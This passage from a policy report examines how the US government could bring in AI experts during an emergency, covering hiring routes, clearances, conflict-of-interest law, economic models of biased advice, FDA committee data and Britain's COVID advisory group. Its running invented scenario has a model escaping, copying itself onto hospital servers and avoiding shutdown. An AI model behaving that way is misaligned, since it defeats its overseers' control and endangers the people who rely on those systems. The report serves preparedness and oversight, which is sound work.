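| Multi-agent interactions | Find out whether copies are cooperating and disrupt them | Frontier developers |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Trace the use of computing power, roll back or shut down models | Frontier developers, cloud companies, some federal agencies |
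| Adversarial defence | Remove hidden triggers and poisoned data, protect the weights | University labs, frontier developers |
| Application-layer security | Block jailbreaks and malicious instructions | Mostly private companies |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive training data | Frontier developers |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's controls against official standards | NIST, research centres such as MITRE |

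Frontier developers appear in most rows because their teams often cover the whole range and have worked on the systems most likely to be involved. Their staff are also the hardest to hire, because of their pay, shares and, in many cases, citizenship. Staff at federally funded research and development centres are probably the easiest to bring in. These centres are independent bodies, such as MITRE and RAND, that do long-term research for government. Many of their staff already have clearances and know how agencies work, but there are too few of them to fill the gap.

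Most academics have no company shares to give up, but they are scattered across many universities. Non-profit researchers tend to be motivated by the public interest and to expect lower pay, but there aren't many of them. Some independent researchers have the right skills but only a bachelor's degree, so a federal hiring office might overlook them.

People who know both AI and another relevant field, such as biology or network defence, are rare everywhere. Interviewees told LawAI that the US government has plenty of cyber specialists but relatively few who also understand AI. People with both kinds of expertise would be very useful for translating between specialists, because a virologist and a machine-learning engineer who have just met won't develop a common technical vocabulary in a couple of days.

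### Staff, budgets and pay

Only $10–20 million of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion budget for fiscal year 2025 went to CAISI, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Britain's AISI started with about $134 million and was due to receive $88 million for fiscal year 2026. The EU AI Office started with about $54 million and had more than 100 experts by November 2025, though many of them presumably work on enforcing the AI Act rather than analyzing models. LawAI reported in the same month that frontier developers employed hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

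Egan and colleagues estimate that CAISI would need 100 staff, about five times as many as it had, and $59.2 million a year to do the work the AI Action Plan gave it. The estimate covers ordinary evaluation work and does not allow for a long emergency.

The highest salary in NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal year 2025 was $164,000. On 1 November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team. An evaluator who cares about public service might accept the lower salary. The most sought-after researchers seem much less likely to, since LawAI puts their yearly pay packages in the millions or tens of millions of dollars.

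The US government also lost some of its experts. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 specialists for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but some later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer of paid departure. Senior leaders and technical staff left the Pentagon's main AI office in 2025. In early 2025 the administration also disbanded a Homeland Security advisory board on AI safety and dismissed the members of the board that investigated major cyber incidents. A hiring freeze made it harder to replace people, although it exempted national security and public safety jobs.

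Leadership kept changing in 2026. Sacks left the AI czar's post in March, and Clayton took on two more jobs in the autumn in addition to his intelligence post. In October, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called on the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

### The US routes into government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows secondments, in which an employer lends someone to an agency and often keeps paying them. Universities, federally funded research centres and registered non-profits can lend people who have worked for them for at least 90 days. For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, can't lend staff this way, and independent researchers don't qualify. It is unclear whether OpenAI can, because it has both non-profit and for-profit parts.

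A secondment usually takes three to six months to arrange and can take a year. In theory, an agency and a new partner could negotiate an agreement within days, but LawAI estimates that the agency's legal review could take two weeks or more if it is dealing with several partners at once. A seconded expert can lead a project and assign work but can't supervise federal staff. The lender can also recall the expert at any time, which is a serious weakness because a university or evaluator may want its best people back during an AI crisis.

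Nearly all agencies can also appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, including frontier developers. These appointments avoid the usual competitive hiring process and could be quick, but the agency first has to check that the duties are lawful. Experts and consultants can lead projects, but they can't supervise federal staff, make final policy decisions, fill in during staff shortages or do the work of the agency's regular employees. Because CAISI's own staff evaluate models, CAISI might struggle to justify appointing an outsider to evaluate one, even if it needed ten more evaluators.

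Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring approved by the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The most promising exception for an emergency covers a "critical hiring need". Agencies can use it to hire people from any employer and give them the same work as regular staff, but only for 30 days, which can be extended once by another 30. A separate exception lets university faculty serve for up to 130 working days a year. Schedule A hiring generally takes weeks or months, though LawAI thinks an agency could conceivably use the critical-need exception within days or a couple of weeks. OPM can approve new exceptions without Congress, so it could write one for AI emergencies fairly easily.

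An agency gives special government employee status to someone it is hiring by another route, if it expects them to serve no more than 130 days in a year. Their underlying appointment determines what they can do. The main benefit of the status is that they can keep drawing a company salary for days when they also work for the government, which most federal employees can't do. The agency must estimate their days before they start, and its ethics lawyers may still need time to examine their outside interests.

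The government can also pay an organization for its staff's work instead of hiring them. Almost any company, university or non-profit can qualify as a contractor. If an agency already has a standing contract that lets it order services as needed, a new order takes a few weeks to two months. Setting up a standing contract takes several months or more, and choosing a supplier through ordinary procurement can take up to two years. In an emergency, officials can invoke "unusual and compelling urgency" to skip full competition. Some agencies can also use flexible agreements that are exempt from many procurement rules, but these are meant for research and prototypes, and CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has no power to sign them.

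Contractors can diagnose a fault, carry out a containment measure and advise officials, but they can't exercise the government's discretion or direct federal employees. Agencies are also supposed to keep enough expertise in-house to judge a contractor's advice and come up with alternatives. An agency that hires contractors because it has no experts of its own would find that very difficult.

### Clearances and citizenship

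A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours. A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000. Even someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.

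An interim clearance, which an agency can grant after a first review of the paperwork, can save several months. One interviewee told LawAI that the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for interim clearances to days or weeks. But agencies differ in how much access they give people with interim clearances, and some give so little that the person can't do much. Agencies also often reject people who have used illegal drugs within the past year, including marijuana in states that have legalised it.

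People who aren't US citizens can't get a clearance, although agencies can sometimes give them limited access. The citizenship requirement rules out much of the field. According to White House figures cited by LawAI, 59% of AI-related doctorates from American institutions in 2022 went to noncitizens.

Clearances matter less when most of the evidence comes from the developer, whose activity logs and customer records are confidential but not normally state secrets. A researcher without a clearance could help explain why a commercial model copied itself onto hospital software servers, but she couldn't do much if officials suspected a foreign state and most of the evidence came from intercepted communications. Officials could give uncleared researchers only the technical evidence, but then the people who understood the model would be missing from the meetings where intelligence officers discussed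 who was behind the incident.

### Company shares and the law

The federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances. The ban also covers matters that would affect, in the same way, the finances of her spouse, her outside employer, or anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job. The statute applies to special government employees too.

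Technology companies often pay staff partly in stock that vests over several years, which employees receive only if they stay. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the conflict-of-interest rules for federal agencies, advises that a potential conflict begins as soon as someone is granted such an award, even if none of it has vested.

An employee can normally resolve a conflict of interest by selling her shares or recusing herself, but neither works well here. She can't sell stock that hasn't vested, and few people would give up years of expected pay for two weeks of public service. Selling wouldn't be enough anyway, because the statute also counts the interests of her current employer. If the matter is that company's own runaway model, she would have to resign to remove the conflict entirely.

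Alternatively, the official who appoints her can grant a written waiver before she starts. She must first disclose the interest, and the official must find it too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. For special government employees who sit on federal advisory committees, the official can instead grant a waiver because the need for their services outweighs the conflict. Ethics regulations also exempt some small holdings of publicly traded shares. The US government used waivers during the financial crises of 2008 and 2020, so there is precedent for granting them under pressure. But an official would find it hard to call an interest small when it makes up much of a researcher's wealth and depends on the outcome of the incident.

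Contractors' employees mostly fall outside these rules because they aren't federal employees. A contractor's engineer can own shares in the firm that employs her while she advises the government. The law is therefore stricter about the financial interests of people who formally join the government than about those of contractors who may do much the same work. Agencies still have to watch for organisational conflicts, such as a firm using one contract to gain an unfair advantage in winning the next.

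### A researcher wanted within 72 hours

Suppose that in the invented case, officials decide late on Friday that they need a particular safety researcher in Washington by late Monday. She works for the developer whose model has escaped, and she has studied how this model behaves when it tries to avoid shutdown. She is a US citizen without a clearance, manages nobody and has a lot of unvested stock. She is willing to come.

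The agency cannot bring her in on secondment because her employer is a for-profit company. It can legally appoint her as an expert, but it has to define her duties, review them and show that no regular employee already does the work. If she is going to CAISI to test the model, a cautious lawyer could spend the whole weekend deciding whether regular employees already do that.

Schedule A's critical-need exception is her best chance of becoming a federal employee. It allows her to do the same work as CAISI's staff, and a determined agency could conceivably have the paperwork ready by Monday. Special government employee status would let her company keep paying her. She would still not have a clearance. Setting up a new employee's computer and access to buildings and files normally takes a few weeks, though an agency could presumably do this faster for one person.

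The conflict-of-interest statute is a bigger problem than the paperwork. Almost any useful work on the incident would affect her company's finances, and therefore her own. Without a waiver, she could commit a crime by giving the advice officials brought her in to give. An ethics lawyer could limit her to explaining how the model works and keep her out of decisions about the company. But if she says the copies are likely to spread, officials will probably shut the model down, so it's unclear how much this limit would achieve.

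A contract avoids the statute. If the government already had a suitable contract with her employer, it could perhaps redirect the work to the incident, and she could start quickly, but the government would then be paying the company for advice on the company's own failure. A contract with an independent firm would bring her in only if she left her job and joined that firm.

A lesser-known exception also lets agencies accept unpaid help in emergencies that threaten life or property. A threat to hospitals might qualify. Lawyers would still have to decide whether a volunteer working under federal direction counted as an employee under the ethics laws.

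Most likely, the government would not hire her. She would answer officials' questions on a video call from the company's office, as its employee. The call could start within an hour and would require no appointment, waiver or clearance, as long as nobody discussed classified information. But she would owe her duties to the company, its lawyers could sit beside her, and officials would have no right to her time or her notes. The ethics rules would have kept her off the federal payroll because of her conflict of interest, but the government would still depend on her just as much.

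The other candidates would be somewhat easier to bring in. A researcher at METR could come on secondment if an agreement already existed, and would probably have no shares in the developer. A researcher at a rival developer would be barred from a secondment too, and would have shares whose value the incident might affect, although her lawyers could more easily argue that the effect was indirect. Nearly all of them would have the best chance of arriving by Monday if an agency had hired and cleared them months earlier and kept them on call. LawAI's main proposal, a national reserve corps, is based on that idea.

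### What the government already has

The US government still has much of the competence needed to run a response, including people with no equivalent at a frontier developer. LawAI asked only about technical AI specialists, and assumed they would join teams that already included cyber defenders, biosecurity experts and people used to coordinating agencies. In its scenario of an attack on the electricity grid, officials suggested that the task force would include the FBI, the Energy Department, CISA, emergency managers and power regulators.

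Officials also know things that developers can't legally know. In one of LawAI's scenarios, a model pieces together classified details of American satellite coverage from public sources, and the company's testers release the model because they can't recognise the details as secret. The same problem has arisen in practice with nuclear weapons. Egan and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models, and argue that assessing these risks requires government expertise.

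CAISI's staff have also had some access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. In September 2025 both companies wrote that CAISI and AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, and Anthropic also credited the two bodies with helping improve its monitoring and response procedures. The companies had reasons to be polite, since they wanted to stay on good terms with the agencies. Still, finding weaknesses that a developer's own staff had missed is good evidence of skill, and suggests that a small government team can be useful if it gets access to models early.

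But access was voluntary and uneven. Egan and colleagues note that the published documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not mention sharing information with the government. They also mention a report that lawyers had advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of possible liability. CAISI might therefore know one company's escaped model fairly well but have no prior knowledge of another's.

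AI systems may reduce the number of human experts a government needs, as Hugging Face's quick reconstruction of the July intrusion suggests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Egan and colleagues. With tools like these, CAISI's 20 or so employees could get through much more evidence in a weekend than a team of that size otherwise could.

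This would partly replace dependence on the developers' staff with dependence on their products. A government could arrange in advance for access without the safety filters that hindered Hugging Face, but the supplier might be the company under investigation, and a model closely related to the one that escaped might share its faults. An openly downloadable model run on the government's own machines would avoid both problems but would be less capable. Egan and colleagues observe that such models tend to gain new capabilities soon after frontier models do. The agency would still need someone who could tell when the model's analysis of the logs was wrong.

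## What theory and experiments show about advisers with a stake

If the government can't hire the researcher in the invented case, officials will take her advice over a video call while her pay depends on what they decide. Her advice is worth having if she knows much more than anyone else and wants roughly what the public wants, but it is harder to say how much extra knowledge makes up for a given gap between her interests and the public's. Economists have a standard model of that trade-off, and psychologists have tested what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Some of the best data on real decisions come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose outside advisers vote on drugs in public, often while having financial ties to drug companies. None of these researchers were studying AI or emergencies, so their findings apply only in part.

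### A model of biased advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice from an expert who knows the facts but whose aims differ from the decision-maker's. In their model, the expert can say anything without penalty, the decision-maker can't check it, and both know how far their aims differ.

In the simplest version, the true state is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decider wants an action equal to the true state. The decider's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The expert wants an action higher than the true state by a fixed amount, b, which measures the expert's bias.

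For Friday's incident, let the true state be the best moment to cut off the affected servers, with 0 meaning now and 1 meaning ten hours from now. If officials act too early, the hospitals lose their scheduling software before they have switched to paper, and if officials act too late, the copies have time to spread. The developer wants to wait an hour longer than is best for the public, so b is 0.1. Perhaps its engineers hope to find a less embarrassing fix.

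Without any advice, the official does best by picking the midpoint, five hours. The expected loss is the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/12 or about 0.083. Its square root is about 0.29, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.9 hours.

The developer knows the best moment to act but wants officials to act an hour later, so no precise figure it gives is credible. If officials took its figure at face value, it would add an hour. If they subtracted an hour to correct for this, it would add two, and so on. A vaguer statement can still be credible. Suppose officials expect to hear only whether the best moment is before or after the three-hour mark. If they hear "before", they act in the middle of that range, at one and a half hours, and if they hear "after", they act at six and a half. When the best moment is exactly three hours, the developer would like them to act at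 four, which is two and a half hours from either of those times, so it has no preference between the two statements. When the best moment is earlier, it prefers the earlier action, and when it is later, it prefers the later one. The developer therefore has no reason to lie about which side of three hours the best moment falls on.

It can't credibly distinguish three ranges, though. Distinguishing n ranges is possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.1, that expression equals 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three.

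Within each range, the remaining error variance is the width squared divided by 12. That is 0.0075 for the lower range, which comes up 30% of the time, and 0.041 for the upper range, which comes up 70% of the time. The average is about 0.031, so a one-hour disagreement leaves the official with a typical error of 1.8 hours, even though the developer knows the answer to the minute. Most of the loss comes with the reassuring statement. An admission that time is short is much more informative, and it goes against the developer's interest.

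An honest adviser who knows less than the developer is the better choice only if the error variance left after her advice is below 0.031. She may not need to know much to meet that threshold, since telling officials only whether the best moment was in the first five hours or the last five would bring the variance down to 0.021. But an outsider who hasn't seen any logs might not be able to tell even that.

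The developer also does worse when officials can't trust its exact figure, with an expected loss of 0.041 instead of 0.01. A company with a small bias therefore has a selfish reason to commit to honesty in advance, for instance by giving officials direct access to its logs.

All this assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative statements available, which they may not. If officials have decided to ignore the company, it has no reason to say anything useful, and they are then right to ignore it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

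### Letting the expert decide

Officials could instead let the developer choose the moment. It would always act exactly an hour late, for a loss of b squared, or 0.01, which is a third of the loss from taking its advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decider generally does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decider's own uncertainty. Delegating works better because the developer uses everything it knows, whereas officials who ask for advice get only a crude summary.

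The expected loss to the public in the example depends on the size of the bias:

| Arrangement | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Official decides on the expert's advice | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Expert decides | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

At b = 0.3, when the developer wants to wait three hours too long, its advice cannot distinguish even two ranges and so carries no information. The loss is 0.083 if officials decide alone and 0.09 if they delegate, so they should decide alone. Delegating is better than deciding alone only when the bias is below about 0.29, and advice becomes worthless at 0.25. In this example, taking advice is therefore never the best of the three options.

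Most governments would want to delegate but keep a veto. Dessein finds that a veto typically leaves the decider worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, probably because an expert who fears a veto proposes what officials will accept, which may not be what the facts call for. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* disputes the broader case for delegation, on the grounds that a minister can sometimes do better by keeping the decision and hearing the expert through a senior official with the opposite bias, who filters the expert's advice.

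The case for delegation is also weaker when there are only two options. Suppose officials can cut off the servers either now or in ten hours. They prefer to wait if the best moment is more than five hours away, and the developer prefers to wait if it is more than four hours away. The developer will recommend the option it would have chosen, and officials do best to follow that recommendation, so the result is the same as under delegation. Officials lose nothing by keeping the formal decision, and they can change course if other evidence comes in. Many choices in an acute incident, such as whether to revoke a set of access keys, are closer to a choice between two options than to picking a point on a scale.

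### What the model leaves out

In real life, a company that misleads officials risks prosecution and lawsuits, and it will have to deal with the same officials again. Both pressures should make its statements more reliable than the model predicts, although BP still understated the flow of oil from its blown-out well in 2010. The pressures are weaker if a company's executives think the truth would ruin them anyway.

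Officials can also check some of the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it. In the simplest of these models, the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything the expert holds back, and an expert who expects this hands over nearly everything. Activity logs come close to that kind of evidence. But the reasoning works only if officials know that the company has the relevant logs and has understood them. An official who assumed that OpenAI was concealing something when it stayed silent just after its July alert would have been mistaken.

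Officials also don't know how large the bias is. The researcher on the call may want exactly what the public wants, or she may be thinking mainly about her shares. Officials will reject good advice if they overestimate her bias and wait too long if they underestimate it.

The squared loss may be the most misleading assumption for an emergency, because it treats acting an hour early and an hour late as equally bad. If the copies could spread too far to be recalled after the best moment had passed, being late would be far worse than being early. Delegation, under which the developer always acts an hour late, is the best arrangement at b = 0.1, but would then become the worst. Officials who feared such a spread would probably act immediately, whatever the developer told them. But the developer would presumably fear this too, so its aims might move closer to the public's as the stakes rose.

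### Consulting a second expert

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) added a second expert to the model. Both experts know the true state, and the second speaks after hearing the first.

If two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the biases are 0.025 and about 0.11. When consulted alone, the less biased expert can credibly say which of four ranges the truth lies in, and the official's loss is 0.0083. When both experts' statements affect the decision, the loss is at least 0.0247, because the less biased expert becomes less precise in response to the more biased one. If neither expert knew about the other, the official could combine their statements and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081. Two employees of one developer would probably be biased in the same direction,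 so an official who wants both opinions should ask for them separately.

Experts with opposite biases can be far more useful. Suppose a safety researcher who has long warned about escaped models would rather cut off the servers too early, while the developer wants to cut them off an hour too late. The researcher speaks first, and the official follows her recommendation unless the developer then asks for at least two more hours, in which case the official follows the developer. If she names the right time, the developer gains nothing by objecting, because a cut-off two hours later would be an hour later than it wants, and hers is only an hour earlier. If she names too early a time, the developer does gain by objecting, and the cut-off ends up later than if she had been honest, so she tells the truth.

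This works whenever the best moment is less than eight hours away. If it is later than that, the official learns only that it lies in the last two hours. The expected loss falls to about 0.0007, a typical error of 15 minutes. Even at b = 0.3, where the developer's advice is worthless on its own, the second adviser would reduce the loss to 0.018. The size of her bias does not affect this result. But if both advisers are extreme (a bias of 0.5 or more in this example), the official learns nothing from either.

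Krishna and Morgan's model assumes that both experts know the truth, but in an AI incident the critic usually wouldn't. A safety researcher without the logs can't name the right moment to act, so the developer has no correct answer to endorse. Krishna and Morgan themselves call their model a partial description, because real experts have imperfect information and know different things. Still, it gives officials a reason to share a developer's logs with someone inclined to shut the AI model down, even if they would never let that person make the decision.

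### Disclosing a conflict of interest

When governments can't remove a conflict of interest, they often ask the adviser to declare it, as the EU does with its scientific panel on AI. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how well this works. Their volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with written advice from people who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others if it was high. In some groups, the experimenters told the guessers about the conflict.

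People who knew about the conflict of interest generally didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Some of this was strategic, since an adviser who expects to be discounted has a reason to exaggerate to compensate. Crawford and Sobel's model has the same spiral of exaggeration and discounting, except that real listeners discount too little. Advisers may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments and again concluded that disclosure can hurt the people it should protect.

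Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. A patient who turns down a drug trial after her doctor has disclosed a stake in it appears to be accusing him of corruption. She may trust him less but feel more pressure to agree. An official who needs a company's engineers for the rest of the night could be in a similar position.

Later experiments differ on how serious these effects are. In some, feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the encouraging results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has earlier findings to defend, but the objection seems right for an AI incident, where a researcher advising the government would probably believe what she was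 saying.

The coin experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, since the experimenters controlled who had a conflict of interest and who was told about it. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in an emergency. The volunteers were playing for small sums and couldn't ask for a log file or a second opinion. An official can ask for both, and an independent account would make it easier to judge how far to discount the company's. In a real incident there would be sanctions for bad advice, but the feedback that might teach an official whom to trust would mostly come after the decision.

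### How drug advisers vote

The FDA's advisory committees, made up mainly of outside experts, vote on whether drugs are safe and effective, though the agency can disregard the result. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' reported financial ties with 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. On average, half of a committee's meetings included at least one person with a conflict, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a summary by the Milbank Memorial Fund, whose journal published the study. Consulting work made up 34% of the conflicts and ownership interests 25%.

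Members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) were more likely to vote its way, with odds 1.49 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of supporting the sponsor, a member with sponsor-only ties would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on advisory boards solely for the sponsor, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would turn 50% into about 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not clearly differ from members with none. Their odds ratio was 1.16, and the gap could easily be chance. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports similar figures that Pham-Kanter later gave at a conference, with a ten-point increase for a tie to the sponsor and a rise from 50% to 85% for an advisory role or an ownership stake.

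One plausible explanation is that ties to competing companies bias an adviser in opposite directions, because one firm's new drug takes sales from another's. An evaluator who works for several AI developers might be more balanced than one who works for a single developer, but that advantage might be smaller if all the developers feared the same shutdown order.

The data can't show whether money changed anyone's vote, because companies may invite people who already like their products onto their advisory boards. An adviser who was sympathetic to begin with wouldn't change her mind after selling her shares, but recusal would work in either case.

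Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 5,719 votes at 316 meetings, they found almost no evidence that conflicts affected votes. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA's eventual decision to approve a drug. They object that Pham-Kanter counted every question on which members voted, up to 17 at one meeting, so a few meetings could account for her main result.

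That is a fair criticism, but Golec and Cooper's own approach has a bigger problem. Among the conflicts whose type they knew, 89% involved competitors and only 25% involved the sponsor, so an average over all conflicts could easily hide a bias among members with ties to the sponsor alone. The FDA's decision is also a doubtful measure of who was right, because the agency usually follows its committees. AJMC reports a separate study in which the agency agreed with them 86% of the time. Golec and Cooper's institute took corporate donations and had a Pfizer lawyer on its board, which is a reason to check their analysis.

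Even a real bias may rarely change a committee's decision. In a 2006 study of 76 votes on individual drugs, cited by the economics website Econlib, excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed any result. Four of the study's five researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that has often criticised the drug industry, so they had little reason to play down the problem. But when a cancer panel reviewed three immunotherapies, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the disputed uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for the others. One of the six results would have been different without the members who had waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. Most FDA committees have 11 to 13 members, which dilutes any one person's bias, but there is no such protection when a government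 consults a lone expert by video call.

Excluding people with conflicts also has drawbacks. After Congress tightened the rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007, the share of meetings with at least one conflicted member fell from 70–90% to 3% by 2010. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader one. They also report that average expertise dropped sharply after the law and votes for approval went up. The law may have made committees more lenient when Congress wanted them stricter, though the mix of drugs under review could also have changed. An earlier study for the FDA had found that more expert members were more likely to need conflict-of-interest waivers.

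Golec and Cooper describe a study by Susan Moffitt of new drugs from 1986 to 2009. Drugs that went to a committee before approval had fewer safety problems later, but problems were more likely when the meeting included members with conflicts of interest. The conflicts may have led to worse advice, or the riskier drugs may have been in specialised fields where nearly every expert had worked for a company.

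Committee members appointed to represent the public may have less obvious ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, argue that the FDA has paid too little attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take drug company money. The same concern applies to academics who rely on a developer's computing power.

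These studies are more realistic than the coin experiments, since the advisers were real experts and their votes had consequences. But the advisers had time to read the evidence, and the FDA had its own scientists to review it. The FDA also kept out people with the largest interests, and after 2007 it granted waivers only for interests of up to $50,000. A frontier researcher's unvested shares could be worth millions, so the FDA results may understate how much such a stake would sway her.

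The setting can also affect what advisers say. At the conference AJMC covered, Sean Tunis, who had worked with a similar committee for Medicare, recalled that experts would raise doubts about a drug in private but almost never in public. The committee eventually changed its voting questions to ask for ratings, which let members assess the evidence without appearing to make the decision. Officials on Friday night could ask each expert separately how likely the copies are to spread by morning, before asking anyone whether to cut off the servers.

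## Scientific and industry advisers in the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments facing COVID-19 needed outside experts at short notice and then relied on them for two years. In Britain, a council of scientists called SAGE advised ministers but could not make decisions, while Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, led the effort to secure vaccines. The US government gave a similar job to Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive. Bingham, Slaoui and the scientist who chaired SAGE all had financial ties to the drug industry.

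### How SAGE worked

The UK government's chief scientific adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and picks its scientists to suit the questions. Patrick Vallance, the adviser in 2020, called the first COVID meeting on 22 January, two months before Britain locked down. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired the group because this was a health emergency. SAGE's earlier emergencies had been short, but for COVID it met 105 times in two years and drew on more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), Hallett's second report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

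Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of names with SAGE's secretariat, and included people who had worked on earlier outbreaks such as Ebola. This was quick, but Vallance admitted to the inquiry that it favoured scientists who were already known. Two London universities dominated the modelling sub-group, and one of its members, Leon Danon, thought its advice was less robust as a result. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science sub-group, said there had been no time to search more widely. Only people who could get away from their jobs and homes for long periods could contribute much.

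After each meeting the secretariat wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, which the two chairs approved and sent around government. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. At first the advice also went to COBR, the government's crisis committee. But in mid-March, as the country was entering its first lockdown, ministers set up a new group of committees, and Vallance said that until May it was less clear how scientific advice was reaching them.

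Very little information passed from ministers to SAGE. Vallance and Whitty deliberately didn't tell SAGE what ministers were saying, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them guessing about what the government wanted. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, said the group was slow to study lockdowns in early March because he wasn't sure that ministers would accept anything so radical. The same could easily happen in an AI incident. An engineer might not mention cutting off a whole cloud region because she assumes no minister would agree to it, so the minister might never learn that it was possible.

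### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

At first, the government published neither SAGE's minutes nor the names of those who attended. Vallance told the inquiry that the established practice was to release minutes once a crisis was over. Officials also worried about security and about ministers' need to consider options in private. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, was responsible for the decision.

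This was hard to defend while ministers were telling the public they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. David King, chief scientific adviser from 2000 to 2007, responded that spring by setting up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who assessed the government's strategy and gave their advice in public. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist, told the inquiry that the early secrecy was the main reason the group existed.

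Vallance agreed that SAGE should have published from the beginning, and he started the process that led to publication. The first papers came out on 20 March 2020. On 4 May the names of participants who had consented were published, and on 29 May the minutes of every meeting to that date. By the end of April 2021, the total had reached 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

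Being publicly known as advisers exposed some scientists to violence and threats. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Someone threatened to cut the throats of the family of Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy. Devi Sridhar, who served on Scotland's equivalent of SAGE and received death threats, said she did not know whether she would do it again. Whitty wanted governments to publish scientific advice by default but worried that publishing names could deter the best people. This concern is also serious for AI because the pool of experts is small. But if the names are secret, nobody outside government can check whether an adviser owns shares in the developer.

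### What the inquiry found

Hallett judged that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure and didn't need fundamental change. She was much more critical of the governments it advised, summing up their response as "too little, too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) cites modelling which suggests that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier.

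The BBC reported that key advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading. Until mid-March they had planned to use milder restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer, and Vallance said they had been "wrong" to think they could be so precise. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry never asked why advisers had accepted faulty assumptions. Heneghan isn't a neutral critic, since he was among the dissenting scientists Johnson consulted in September 2020. But Hallett's chapter on scientific advice is mostly about how the system was organised, and honest experts in a well-organised group can still be wrong about something new.

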